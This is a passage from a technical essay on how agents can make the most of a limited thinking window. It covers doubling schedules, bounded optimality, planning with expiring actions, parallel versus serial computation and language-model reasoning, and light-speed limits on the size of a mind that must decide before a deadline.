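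An agent that can predict the closing time can scale its doubling schedule so that a run ends exactly then. The factor falls to 2 if the prediction is right and is still at most 4 if it is wrong. For a predicted closing time of 20 seconds, the last run would take 10 seconds. If the window closes even slightly early, that run is worthless and the factor returns to about 4. If the agent instead schedules the run to end 10% early, the run still finishes when the window closes up to 10% before the predicted time, and the factor is 2.2 when the prediction is right.

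A predicted probability distribution of closing times is less fragile than a single predicted time. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that if the agent knows the distribution, some doubling schedule brings the factor down to 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. The factor here is the average closing time divided by the average length of the last finished run. They also proved that for the hardest distribution, performance worsens only gradually as the prediction gets less accurate.

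### The best program for a given machine

A designer who knows the odds of the window closing doesn't have to double the length of each run. Suppose a contract algorithm's quality follows the curve in the worked example, the closing risk is 0.05 per second, and the last finished answer takes effect automatically. A single run of 11 seconds has an expected value of 0.385. Doubling the run length, starting from 1 second, gives 0.433, and successive runs of 4, 10, 20 and 40 seconds give 0.465.

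Russell and Subramanian turned this kind of comparison into a definition of rationality. An agent is *bounded optimal* if no other program that its machine could run has a higher expected value in its environment:

$$l_\text{opt} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected value of running program *l* on *M* in the range of environments $\mathbf{E}$. A chess program that finds the perfect move after the clock has run out scores badly because $V$ includes the consequences of being late.

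The definition also deals with the regress problem, because any time a program spends managing its own thinking counts against it. The agent no longer has to justify each deliberation, but its designer has to find the right program, which may be very hard. Russell and Subramanian found optimal programs for a simple class of agents and expected strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for more complex ones.

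Their agents choose from a set of decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time. When the deadline is random and a signal announces it, the best program is generally a sequence that starts with quick procedures and moves on to slower, better ones.

In their small example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is fixed at 10 seconds, the agent should run the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within those 10 seconds, that procedure has an expected value of only 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives 0.25. (The 5-second procedure alone also gives 0.25, so in this case the sequence is no better than the best single choice.)

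The sequence had a clearer advantage in a simulated mail sorter, which had to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrived. Russell and Subramanian gave it 40 neural networks, ranging from fast and inaccurate to slow and accurate. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Making the arrival times more variable hardly affected the sequence.

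If the designer doesn't know the distribution of deadlines, doubling the time limit becomes useful again. Russell and Subramanian joined the best programs for fixed deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 time units, and so on. In their simple setting, if a signal marks the deadline, the combined program running on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as the best program for any particular distribution running on the original machine.

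### How sure to be before acting

An agent that gets no warning can still watch its own progress and act once it is sure enough.

Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, analysed an agent that chooses between two hypotheses while observations arrive one at a time. Without a deadline, the best policy is to answer when the probability of either hypothesis reaches a fixed threshold. They proved that with a random deadline, the threshold should fall as the deadline becomes more likely to arrive soon.

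Suppose, to simplify, that a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, a missed deadline carries a loss of 2, and one more look would settle the question. If the agent gives its favoured hypothesis probability *p*, answering now has an expected loss of $1-p$. Looking again has an expected loss of $2h$, where *h* is the probability that the window closes first. The agent should therefore answer once *p* reaches $1-2h$. This threshold is 90% when *h* is 5%, and 60% when *h* is 20%.

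Frazier and Yu also simulated cases in which each observation gives only a little information. When they made the deadline more uncertain without changing its average, the threshold fell earlier, because the deadline could come earlier. Raising the penalty for lateness also made the threshold fall earlier, but only slightly, since the shift grew roughly with the logarithm of the penalty.

The result depends on how the closing risk changes over time. Frazier and Yu assume that this risk never decreases and that missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing. If the risk is constant, as in the worked example, the agent faces the same prospects at every moment while the window is open, so the threshold stays level. If the window is likely to close early but otherwise stays open for a long time, the agent may do well to demand more evidence again once the early risk has passed.

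How long an offer stays available can be evidence of its value. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) analyses a reward whose deadline depends on its value, so the agent has to find out whether the reward is good before it disappears. Suppose half of all offers are good, and that good ones disappear at a rate of 10% per second and bad ones at 2%. If an offer is still available after 10 seconds and the agent has learned nothing else about it, the probability that it is good has fallen from 50% to 31%.

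### When each plan has its own deadline

A traveller going to an airport might take a bus or a taxi. The bus plan is useful only if the traveller works it out before the bus leaves, while the taxi plan stays available for longer. Shperberg, Coles and colleagues use this example in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (2019) to introduce a problem in which the window depends on the plan.

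In one model, a single processor divides its time among several unfinished plans. For each plan, the agent knows only probability distributions for the thinking time the plan needs and for its deadline. The agent learns the actual deadline only when it completes the plan, because the last step may depend on a timed event. It tries to maximise the probability of completing at least one plan before that plan's deadline.

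Shperberg and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even if the agent knows every deadline. It becomes easy if the returns to thinking also diminish in a suitable way. Unknown deadlines make the problem harder still, because the best order of attempts may depend on how earlier ones went. A plan that fails quickly may leave enough time for a promising alternative that would otherwise have expired.

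Their practical rule repeatedly gives the next slice of time to the plan with the highest score:

$$Q(i) = \frac{\alpha}{E[D_i]} - \frac{\ln(1 - f_i)}{e_i}$$

Here $E[D_i]$ is the plan's expected deadline, $e_i$ is the most effective amount of thinking for it, and $f_i$ is the probability that this much thinking produces a plan in time. The second part of the score rewards plans that quickly reduce the chance of total failure, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on urgency.

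Suppose each travel plan needs 5 minutes of thought. The bus plan has a 60% chance of working out and expires in 6 minutes, while the taxi plan has an 80% chance and expires in an hour. Without the urgency term, the taxi scores 0.32 and the bus 0.18. The traveller would work on the taxi plan first, miss the bus, and have an 80% chance of success. Starting with the bus plan leaves time for both and raises the chance to 92%. The rule produces this order if $\alpha$ is above about 0.93.

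In tests with unknown deadlines, the rule succeeded 73% of the time on average, against 39% to 45% for the other methods. In the few cases small enough to solve exactly, its success rate was 3 to 7 percentage points below the optimum. But Shperberg and colleagues reported results only for each method's best setting, which for this rule was $\alpha = 0$, and that removes the urgency term. The tests therefore support the second part of the score but not this way of measuring urgency.

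A later version, described in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024), measures urgency by how much harm a delay would do. It compares the benefit of thinking about a plan now with the benefit of thinking about it in a later turn. If each turn lasts 2 minutes, postponing the bus plan by one turn makes it worthless, while postponing the taxi plan does no harm, so the bus plan goes first.

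### Acting before the plan is complete

An agent can sometimes gain thinking time by starting to act. Coles and colleagues describe a robot that has to make dinner by a deadline and puts water on to boil before planning the meal. Suppose dinner is due in 30 minutes, the water takes 12 minutes to boil and the remaining cooking takes 10. The robot has 8 minutes to plan if it has to finish planning first, but 20 if it starts the water at once.

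Acting early can rule out other plans. In the model from *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023), acting gains time but risks a wrong and possibly irreversible choice. As Coles and colleagues describe the model, an action eliminates every unfinished plan whose beginning is inconsistent with it. A step that all the good plans share eliminates none of them, so the agent can take it while still choosing. For example, a robot choosing a menu can start boiling water if every promising menu includes pasta, but this wastes time and fuel if the robot settles on salad.

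Coles and colleagues found that a planner's estimates can be far off early in its search. A bad estimate wastes a little computation if the planner only uses it to guide the search, but can make the whole task fail if the planner uses it to choose an irreversible action. Their planner therefore weighs the benefit of acting now against what it might learn from further search. It outperformed a planner that had to finish planning before it acted only when time was short.

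An agent can also think about its next action while it carries out the current one. If thinking takes 6 seconds and the current action takes 4, the agent is idle for only 2 seconds. *PACE* (Huang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small language model that planned tasks in a simulated kitchen. The system set each thinking budget by the length of the current action, so a 4-second action allowed about 540 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes.

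About two thirds of the thinking took place while the robot was already busy. The system completed 10% of its tasks, compared with about 6% for a version that thought between actions. Most of its failures remained even though most of the thinking no longer delayed the robot.

### Slowing down to think

A driver who is unsure which exit to take may slow down to study the map. Planning programs have usually ruled this out, because they discard the slower of two routes to the same point. Cserna, Ruml and Frank (*Planning Time to Think*, 2017) point out that the slower route can be better if the agent plans while it moves. Their planner, Slo'RTS, estimates how much the extra planning time during a slower action would improve its next decision, and chooses that action if the improvement outweighs the delay.

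Suppose a driver can take one exit that leads to the destination in 60 minutes or another that takes either 40 or 90, with equal probability. Without more information, the driver should take the first exit, because the second averages 65 minutes. If slowing down gives the driver enough time to find out how long the second would take, the expected journey falls to 50 minutes, so slowing down is worthwhile if it adds less than 10 minutes. If the second exit takes either 62 or 68 minutes, the first is faster either way, so more planning can't change the choice and the driver shouldn't slow down.

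Slo'RTS made the same distinction in three constructed cases. It slowed down when an uncertain option had a real chance of being much better than a familiar one. It kept going when neither option was uncertain, or when the two were so similar that the choice hardly mattered. On a simulated highway where the agent could not reverse out of an exit, Slo'RTS reached the goal sooner than a conventional planner. Cserna and colleagues tested the method only on simple grids.

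Sometimes an agent can stop moving while it thinks. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* describes planners that could wait in place if the expected saving from more thought exceeded the length of the wait. In a grid where a wall blocked the direct route, a planner with this option reached the goal in 101 steps, including waiting time, while the planner it was based on took 717. In a large grid full of small obstacles, planning the whole route before moving took 29,578 steps, compared with 2,997 for planners that started at once. The planner with the option to wait did not wait for a full plan, and also took 2,997 steps.

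The method did less well in a grid of nested dead ends. It took 970 steps there, far fewer than the original planner's 5,322, but planning the whole route first took only 166. The method relies on rough estimates of how much further thinking will help, and O'Ceallaigh and Ruml, who designed it, found that the bell curve it assumes was a remarkably poor fit.

Waiting in place is safe only if the window stays open. If the window may close at any time, waiting uses it up, but slowing the approach to a hazard can lengthen it. In the worked example, doubling the average window from 20 to 40 seconds adds 0.13 to the expected value if the best answer takes effect automatically, and 0.15 if the agent gets no warning. Doubling it again, to 80 seconds, adds only 0.09 and 0.14. An action that doubles the window is therefore worth taking only if its other effects reduce the expected value by less than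 the gain from doubling.

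## Can more hardware fit more thinking into the same window?

An agent that can't lengthen its window may still be able to fit more thinking into it by adding processors. This works only as far as the thinking can be divided among them. (Signals also take time to travel between processors, which matters more in larger machines. The calculations here leave that delay out.)

### Total work and the critical path

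The *total work* of a computation, *W*, is the time one processor would need for all its steps. The *critical path*, *C*, is the time taken by the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. On *P* processors, the running time is at least

$$T_P \ge \max\left(C, \frac{W}{P}\right)$$

because *P* processors can do at most *P* seconds of work per second, and a step can't start until the steps it depends on have finished.

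A simple schedule comes close to this limit if it never leaves a processor idle while a step is ready to run. The processors can all be busy for a total of at most *W/P* before they finish the work. When some are idle, every ready step is already running, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter, which can happen for a total of at most *C*. The running time is therefore at most *W/P* + *C*.

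Adding up numbers has a short critical path. One processor needs 1,023 additions to sum 1,024 numbers. With 512 processors, each adds one pair, then half of them add pairs of the results, and so on, until the total is ready after 10 rounds. Sandberg notes that the time grows with the logarithm of the number of items. Given enough processors, an agent with time for 20 rounds instead of 10 could sum about a million numbers.

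Sandberg contrasts this with calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another. A simulation works out each set of positions from the one before, so 1,000 time steps have to run one after another, however many processors are available. Doubling the time available only doubles the number of steps.

Suppose a decision takes 1,000 seconds of work, with a critical path of 50 seconds, and the usable thinking time is 40 seconds. Twenty-five processors have enough capacity for the work, but even a million can't meet the deadline. If each step runs 25% faster, the critical path falls to 40 seconds, and a machine with enough processors can just finish in time.

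*Amdahl's law* describes the common case in which a fraction *s* of the work is serial and the rest divides perfectly:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/P}$$

If the 50 seconds in the example are serial and the other 950 divide perfectly, *s* is 0.05, so the speed-up cannot exceed 20.

| Processors | Original speed | Steps 50% faster | Steps twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 s | 667 s | 500 s |
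| 10 | 145 s | 97 s | 73 s |
| 100 | 59.5 s | 39.7 s | 29.8 s |
| 1,000 | 51.0 s | 34.0 s | 25.5 s |
| No limit | 50 s | 33.3 s | 25 s |

At the original speed, going from 100 processors to 1,000 saves 8.5 seconds. Keeping the 100 processors and making each step 50% faster saves almost 20, enough to meet the deadline. (Steps that are exactly 25% faster are enough only if the divisible work can run alongside the serial part, which Amdahl's law rules out.)

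### A puzzle designed to resist parallel computing

Cryptographers have looked for problems that extra processors can't solve any faster. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. An auction could use this to keep bids sealed until bidding closes. A code that takes a computer a month to break by trial and error wouldn't work, because a thousand computers could divide the possible keys among them and finish about a thousand times as fast.

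Their puzzle uses repeated squaring instead. The solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number *n*, squares that remainder, and so on *t* times. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one.

The puzzle's maker can skip the chain because they know the two secret primes, *p* and *q*, whose product is *n*. Squaring a number *t* times raises it to the power $2^t$, and the maker can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. For example, if *n* is 77, or 7 × 11, and the starting number is 2, a thousand squarings end at 9. The maker divides $2^{1000}$ by 6 × 10, gets a remainder of 16, and reaches the same answer by computing $2^{16}$, which takes four squarings. In a real puzzle, *n* is so large that finding the primes would take the solver far longer than doing all the squarings.

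In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of this kind, LCS35, which required about 80 trillion squarings and was meant to take 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after three and a half years of computation on an ordinary PC processor, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* (2019). A second team, using a new squaring method and a programmable chip, was about to finish after two months.

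Both teams still had to do the squarings one after another, but they did each one faster. At these rates, a squaring took about 1.4 microseconds on Fabrot's processor and about 0.07 microseconds on the chip. Rivest said the resources needed for a squaring had fallen much more than he had predicted. A long critical path can therefore be finished sooner by speeding up each step, but not by buying more processors.

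### Can anyone prove that a problem is serial?

Different procedures for the same problem can have critical paths of different lengths. Adding 1,024 numbers with a running total takes 1,023 additions in sequence, while adding them in pairs takes 10 rounds if the additions in each round happen at the same time. To prove that parallel computing can't speed up a problem much, one has to rule out every procedure with a shorter critical path.

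Such proofs exist for restricted kinds of computation. If each step can combine only two values, a result can depend on at most $2^k$ inputs after *k* rounds. Summing 1,024 numbers this way therefore takes at least 10 rounds on any hardware.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger limit for a search problem. A solver starts at one end of a path and has to say which of two other endpoints is on the same path. It can look up only one point's neighbours at a time. On paths of length *L*, *L* − 1 lookups are enough, but with (*L* − 2)/2 or fewer, the solver can do no better than random guessing. A majority vote among a million independent solvers that each stop this early is therefore no better either.

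For computers in general, the evidence is weaker. Complexity theorists conjecture that some problems a single processor can solve efficiently have no fast parallel method (P ≠ NC). Rivest and colleagues wrote only that repeated squaring seemed sequential and that they knew no obvious way to do much of it in parallel. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) reports that later work proved speeding it up is as hard as finding the primes. But this proof covers only methods that use general arithmetic operations, and the difficulty of finding the primes is itself an assumption.

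Biryukov and colleagues also disproved a similar assumption behind several delay puzzles, that taking a root of a number modulo a 256-bit prime requires about 256 squarings in sequence. Ethereum, a blockchain network, planned to use one of these puzzles, MinRoot, and engineers had already developed a custom chip for it.

The parallel shortcut works because the root of a product is the product of the roots. Many processors multiply the input by different numbers with known roots, until one of them gets a product that splits into small factors. That processor looks up the roots of those factors in a table and combines them. With about 540 million processors, one version computes a root 20 times as fast as the standard method.

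This version uses about 27 million times as much processor time as the standard method, and the calculation ignores delays between processors. Biryukov and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could build such a machine. Projects that had planned to use the puzzles still put those plans on hold.

### One fast mind or many copies

Faster hardware shortens every step, while extra copies of a mind help only with work that can be split among them. So if the two cost the same, faster hardware would be at least as good as extra copies for meeting any single deadline.

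Hanson estimated the cost of speed for emulated minds in a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Because brains consist of many slow parts working at once, and electronic circuits are far faster than brain cells, he expected the cost of an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps a million times human speed. In that range, one emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would cost about as much as 1,000 running at human speed. Beyond it, the cost would rise faster than the speed, becoming infinite at perhaps a billion times human speed. Hanson based these figures on general reasoning about hardware, since there were no emulations to measure.

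He also suggested that short bursts of speed might be cheap if the hardware can absorb the extra heat. That would suit an agent that only occasionally faces a short window.

Sandberg estimates that current computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than the limit for normal matter. Above about $10^{15}$ transitions per second, the energy involved would break chemical bonds.

Copies can match speed when the task is a search and the agent will recognise the answer. The safe-cracker from earlier, with a chance of success of about 10% per second, has an 86.5% chance of opening the safe within 20 seconds. Ten independent copies have the same chance within 2 seconds, since

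$$1 - \left(e^{-0.2}\right)^{10} = 1 - e^{-2} \approx 0.865$$

and so does one safe-cracker who works ten times as fast. But for a calculation that takes 15 seconds and gives no answer until it ends, ten copies with a 10-second window produce nothing. A single mind that is 1.5 times as fast finishes just in time.

Hanson noted that separate copies can also each have the right skills for their own task, while one fast mind has to switch between tasks and may be less suited to each. He still expected a single fast mind to be attractive where coordination matters most, as in writing large, intricate software.

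### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

Language models write their reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so a long chain of reasoning is serial. But separate attempts at the same problem can run in parallel. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) measures delay as the number of tokens on the critical path. By this measure, voting among several complete solutions takes as long as writing one. Solving parts of the problem in parallel can take less time, if the problem allows it.

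Running extra attempts in parallel adds relatively little time on current chips. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can use the same read for many attempts at once. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) measured this on a set of short programming tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model. Eight parallel attempts took 1.73 times as long as one. Fifty took 8.9 times as long, because computation had become the bottleneck.

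Many comparisons of voting and longer reasoning give both the same number of tokens, which doesn't show which is better before a deadline. *L1* (2025) reports that voting is almost always worse when the token totals are equal. But eight parallel attempts of 1,000 tokens each finish much sooner than one attempt of 8,000, so the comparison gives the long chain more time.

Galanti and colleagues compared the two approaches by elapsed time. They used two versions of a model with the same size and design, one of which reasons at length before it answers. The other produced the short attempts, and the system chose among them by running each program on a few visible tests. The table gives accuracy and the time needed for a batch of 40 tasks.

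| Test set | Eight short attempts | One long attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 79.3% in 53 s | 79.5% in 124 s |
| HumanEval+ | 89.9% in 137 s | 91.2% in 84 s |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.0% in 199 s | 51.7% in 186 s |

The short attempts were much faster on the first set and slower on the second. On LiveCodeBench the times were nearly equal, and the difference in accuracy was only about two tasks out of 175. Making 50 short attempts there instead of eight did not help. Eight long attempts reached 62.2% but took 578 seconds. An agent with that much time should therefore use both strategies together.

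An agent can also combine parallel and sequential thinking within a single answer. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) describe a method in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* in which the model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a short summary and uses the summary to write a better answer. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, on a mathematics competition. With about 49,000 tokens on the path to the final answer, its accuracy was 76.9% with one long chain and 86.7% with the combined method, which used more computation in total. They counted tokens as a stand-in for time instead of measuring it.

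#### What limits the parallel attempts

Parallel attempts help only if the system can pick out a good one. When Madaan and colleagues let only wrong drafts into the summary, accuracy dropped sharply. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, compared ways of choosing among the same candidate programs. Running the programs on example inputs gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, while asking the model to judge them gave 376. The model often returned no usable choice, and keeping the first candidate in those cases recovered 61 submissions. Judging also lengthens the critical path, because it can't start until the candidates are ready.

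In some of the tasks, actions changed the environment permanently, so the agent could only compare plans before acting, not make several attempts and discard the bad ones.

If the system chooses by majority vote, errors that all the copies share limit how far extra copies can lower the error rate. If 3% of problems mislead every copy in the same way, the error rate can't fall below 3%, however many copies vote. That limit is still lower than the error rate of a single long chain that levels off at 8%. If the shared errors affect 10% of problems, the long chain is more accurate once it has had enough time. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves a general version of this comparison for equal computing budgets.

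Problems the model rarely solves are another obstacle. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once parallel attempts have solved the easy problems, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation. Mirtaheri and colleagues built mazes that are hard in this way, with a short and a long way on from each junction. A solver with too few steps has to guess the short way at nearly every junction, so the number of independent attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of junctions. In their tests of trained models, making up for a slightly shorter chain of reasoning sometimes took many extra attempts.

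Serial reasoning also works better than voting on long sequences of simple steps. In one such test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), voting improved a model's results only slightly, while step-by-step reasoning with the same number of tokens improved them substantially.

*Parallel-Probe* (2026) found that when a system votes over parallel attempts, a few attempts run much longer than the rest, and the majority answer usually settles well before the longest attempt ends. If the deadline arrives before every attempt finishes, the system can often use the current majority with little loss.

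### Better algorithms

A better algorithm can fit more thinking into a window without new hardware. Sandberg cites an estimate that gains from algorithms are often 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. One of his examples is the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. It reduced the work for *N* data points from about $N^2$ operations to about $N \log N$. For a million points, that is roughly 50,000 times fewer operations.

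When processors are plentiful, an algorithm helps only if it shortens the critical path. In the example with 1,000 seconds of work, an algorithm that halved the work but left the critical path at 50 seconds would still miss the 40-second deadline. The shortcut for modular roots shortened the path by adding an enormous amount of work.

Supposed limits on algorithms can also turn out to be wrong. 3-SAT is the problem of finding settings for *n* yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions. According to the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the worst-case time needed to solve it grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported that week in *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic published its own refutation within hours, according to Geekweek's Polish news report *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy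 łapią się za głowy*. More than 800 papers had relied on the hypothesis.

The growth rate determines how much extra hardware can achieve. If the time for a search doubles with every ten extra variables, a machine with 1,024 times as many processors can handle at most 100 more variables in the same window. If the time instead grew as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, the same increase would take a machine from 10,000 variables to 12,100. (This rate is only an illustration, not that of the new algorithm.)

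According to Geekweek, the refutation has had little practical effect so far because the new method needs enormous hardware. Engineers were also solving many large 3-SAT problems long before the refutation. Sandberg points out that the programs they use for circuit design work on the cases that come up in practice, though they are not efficient on every possible case.

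## How large can a mind be and still decide as one before a deadline?

Adding processors makes a machine bigger, and signals take longer to cross a bigger machine. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km in a second, or 30 cm in a nanosecond. In a computer the size of a planet, a signal from one part may take longer to reach another than the action window lasts.

### The delay ratio

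Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, reviewed the physical limits on computers of planetary size and above, which futurists call "Jupiter brains". The paper measures their internal delays with a simple ratio. The *delay ratio* is the time a signal takes to cross a system, divided by the time of one local processing step:

$$S = \frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed} \times \text{step time}}$$

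If the ratio is well below 1, every part can receive a message from every other part before it takes its next step. If the ratio is 1,000, each part takes a thousand steps before a message arrives from the far side.

For the human brain, Sandberg uses a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of 1 millisecond, which gives a ratio of signal travel time to step time of about 1. A standard microprocessor in 1999 had a ratio between 0.001 and 0.01, so signal delays between its parts were very short compared with a step. The ratio for the internet is about 3, which implies a step of 1 millisecond and a distance of 1,000 km at close to the speed of light. But Sandberg also mentions intercontinental delays of hundreds of milliseconds, which would put the ratio in the hundreds for the same step. The ratio therefore means little without the length and step used to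 calculate it.

Signal delays have since become significant in chips. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, wrote that a clock cycle had become far too short for a signal to cross an entire chip, so the ratio is above 1. One reason is that wires had become slower relative to the switches they connect.

The physicist Seth Lloyd uses almost the same ratio in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* to measure how parallel a computer is. Work that divides into many pieces suits a large computer with its energy spread evenly, but a serial calculation does better with the energy concentrated in a small part of the machine.

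### Keeping every part in step

Suppose a mind fills a sphere of radius *R*, and its signals travel in straight lines at the speed of light, *c*. The longest crossing takes 2*R*/*c*. The average crossing between two points chosen at random takes 36*R*/(35*c*), just over half as long.

Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* derives a size limit from the time a signal takes to cross the mind's full diameter. If every part has to receive a signal from every other within one local step of length *t*, the radius can be at most *tc*/2. If a part has to send a request and receive the reply within that step, the signal crosses twice, and the limit falls to *tc*/4.

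| Local step | Largest radius, one way | Largest radius, request and reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 75 km |
| 0.04 seconds | 6,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km | 7,500 km |

A radius of 6,000 km is close to Earth's. An Earth-sized mind whose parts stay synchronized can therefore take about 25 steps per second, or half as many if each step needs a reply.

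Sandberg's 1999 paper puts the maximum width of a human-like mind running at normal speed at about 30,000 km, more than twice the diameter of the Earth. The human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and light travels 30,000 km in 100 milliseconds. This assumes that the mind's parts have to synchronize only once per thought. If they had to synchronize at every 1-millisecond cycle of its neurons, the mind could be only 300 km across.

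### Crossings before a deadline

To meet a deadline, a mind doesn't have to keep all its parts in step. It only has to exchange enough signals to reach a decision. Suppose the decision needs *k* crossings one after another, so that they all lie on its critical path. In a mind of diameter *D*, they take at least *kD*/*c*. If the usable thinking time is *W*, then

$$\frac{kD}{c} \le W \quad\Rightarrow\quad D \le \frac{cW}{k}$$

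The table gives the largest diameter for decisions that need 1 crossing and for those that need 100. An astronomical unit is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| Usable thinking time | 1 crossing | 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 300 km | 3 km |
| 0.2 seconds | 60,000 km | 600 km |
| 60 seconds | 18 million km | 180,000 km |
| 1 day | 173 astronomical units | 1.7 astronomical units |

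A mind with a minute to decide could be more than 45 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Moon if signals need to cross it only once, but only slightly wider than Jupiter if they need to cross it 100 times.

A simple chain of command needs only one crossing, because each part's report travels one radius in to the centre and the centre's order travels one radius back out. (If the time budget already includes the order's journey as time for sending the command, that journey doesn't count towards *k*.) A decision needs many crossings if the mind's parts have to keep responding to one another, as when they negotiate or when each search result determines where the others should look next.

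The formula leaves out the local thinking between crossings. If each round also needs local work lasting *t*, the limit becomes

$$D \le c\left(\frac{W}{k} - t\right)$$

With 0.2 seconds for 100 crossings, one per round, each round can last at most 2 milliseconds. One millisecond of local work per round halves the largest possible diameter, from 600 km to 300 km. With more than 2 milliseconds of local work per round, a mind of any size would miss the deadline.

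The size limit shrinks in proportion to signal speed. At the brain's 100 metres per second, the same 100 rounds with 1 millisecond of local work allow a diameter of 10 cm, which is also Sandberg's figure for the size of the brain. The 100 rounds are only an illustration, but they show how little a brain could grow if its parts need to exchange signals often and quickly.

The limit *cW*/*k* depends only on the speed of light, the time available and the number of crossings, so faster processors don't raise it. An Earth-sized machine can complete four crossings in 0.2 seconds, whether its processors take a thousand steps per second or a billion. At a billion, each processor takes about 40 million steps during one crossing, but it can use them only for work that doesn't depend on the answer it is waiting for. Large minds therefore have a reason to leave urgent decisions to local parts.

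### How much computation can reach one decision

A longer window gives a mind more time, and it also lets more distant processors contribute. Suppose one place has to make a decision at the end of a window *W*. A processing step can affect the decision only if its result arrives in time. With time *u* remaining, the result can come from at most a distance *cu* away, so the useful processors lie within a sphere of that radius. If each cubic metre performs $\rho$ steps per second, the total number of steps that can affect the decision is

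$$N = \rho\int_0^W \frac{4}{3}\pi (cu)^3\,du = \frac{\pi}{3}\rho c^3 W^4$$

Computation can grow as the fourth power of the window, with three powers coming from the volume and one from the time. Doubling the window doubles the radius, which gives eight times the volume, and each part of that volume has twice as long to work. Halving the window can therefore leave 1/16 of the computation, and cutting the window to a tenth can leave 1/10,000.

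This total assumes the distant processors are already working on the problem when the window opens. If they must first hear about it from the place where the decision will be made, they can be at most half as far away. The total is then an eighth as large, but it still grows with the fourth power of the window's length.

The argument assumes that information has a maximum speed and that only so much of it fits into a given space. *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) discusses these premises together. Without the speed limit, processors at any distance could reply in time, and a builder could pack unlimited processors nearby if there were no density limit. With both limits, some processors in a large enough machine are always too far away to help. Sandberg notes that wormholes, tunnels between distant parts of space, would get around the speed limit, but whether they can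 exist is uncertain.

Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, proved a corresponding limit on running time. If a task needs *T* computations, a parallel machine in *d* dimensions needs a time of at least the order of

$$T^{1/(d+1)}$$

In three dimensions, the minimum number of parallel steps is the fourth root of the total number of steps in the task. A task of a trillion steps therefore takes at least on the order of 1,000 parallel steps, however many processors the machine has. On a flat chip the limit is the cube root, or about 10,000 parallel steps. Markov reviewed many proposed limits on computing and found most too loose to matter in practice, but considered this one reasonably tight.

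Fisher's paper also gives a limit based on the number of inputs, which changes the earlier result for adding numbers in pairs. Without signal delays, adding a billion numbers takes 30 rounds. But if each number occupies one cell of a cube, the cube is 1,000 cells wide, and most of the time is spent moving signals across a distance of that order.

Getting information into a machine can take longer still, because it has to enter through the surface, which grows only with the square of the radius. Prada and Mali (2025) argue in *Realizable Circuit Complexity* that a three-dimensional machine that has to take in all *n* inputs at once needs time that grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*. Fisher's limit for inputs grows only with the cube root.

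#### When the fourth power exaggerates the loss

The fourth power applies to a mind that can draw on more and more hardware as the window lengthens. A machine of fixed size stops gaining volume once signals from its edge have time to arrive. For a sphere of radius *R* that decides at its centre, the total from then on is

$$N = \frac{4}{3}\pi R^3\rho\left(W - \frac{3R}{4c}\right)$$

For an Earth-sized machine, the subtracted time is 0.016 seconds, so cutting its window from 1 second to half a second removes only slightly more than half of the computation. A person's brain is so small that the same is roughly true for almost any decision lasting longer than a few milliseconds.

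The bound also includes steps the mind may not need. If each step of a problem depends on the one before, most of the distant processors are idle, and halving the window only halves the number of steps that fit. Even when a problem divides well, the lost computation may have improved the decision only a little. On the flat part of a performance profile, an agent can lose 15/16 of its computation and still choose almost as well.

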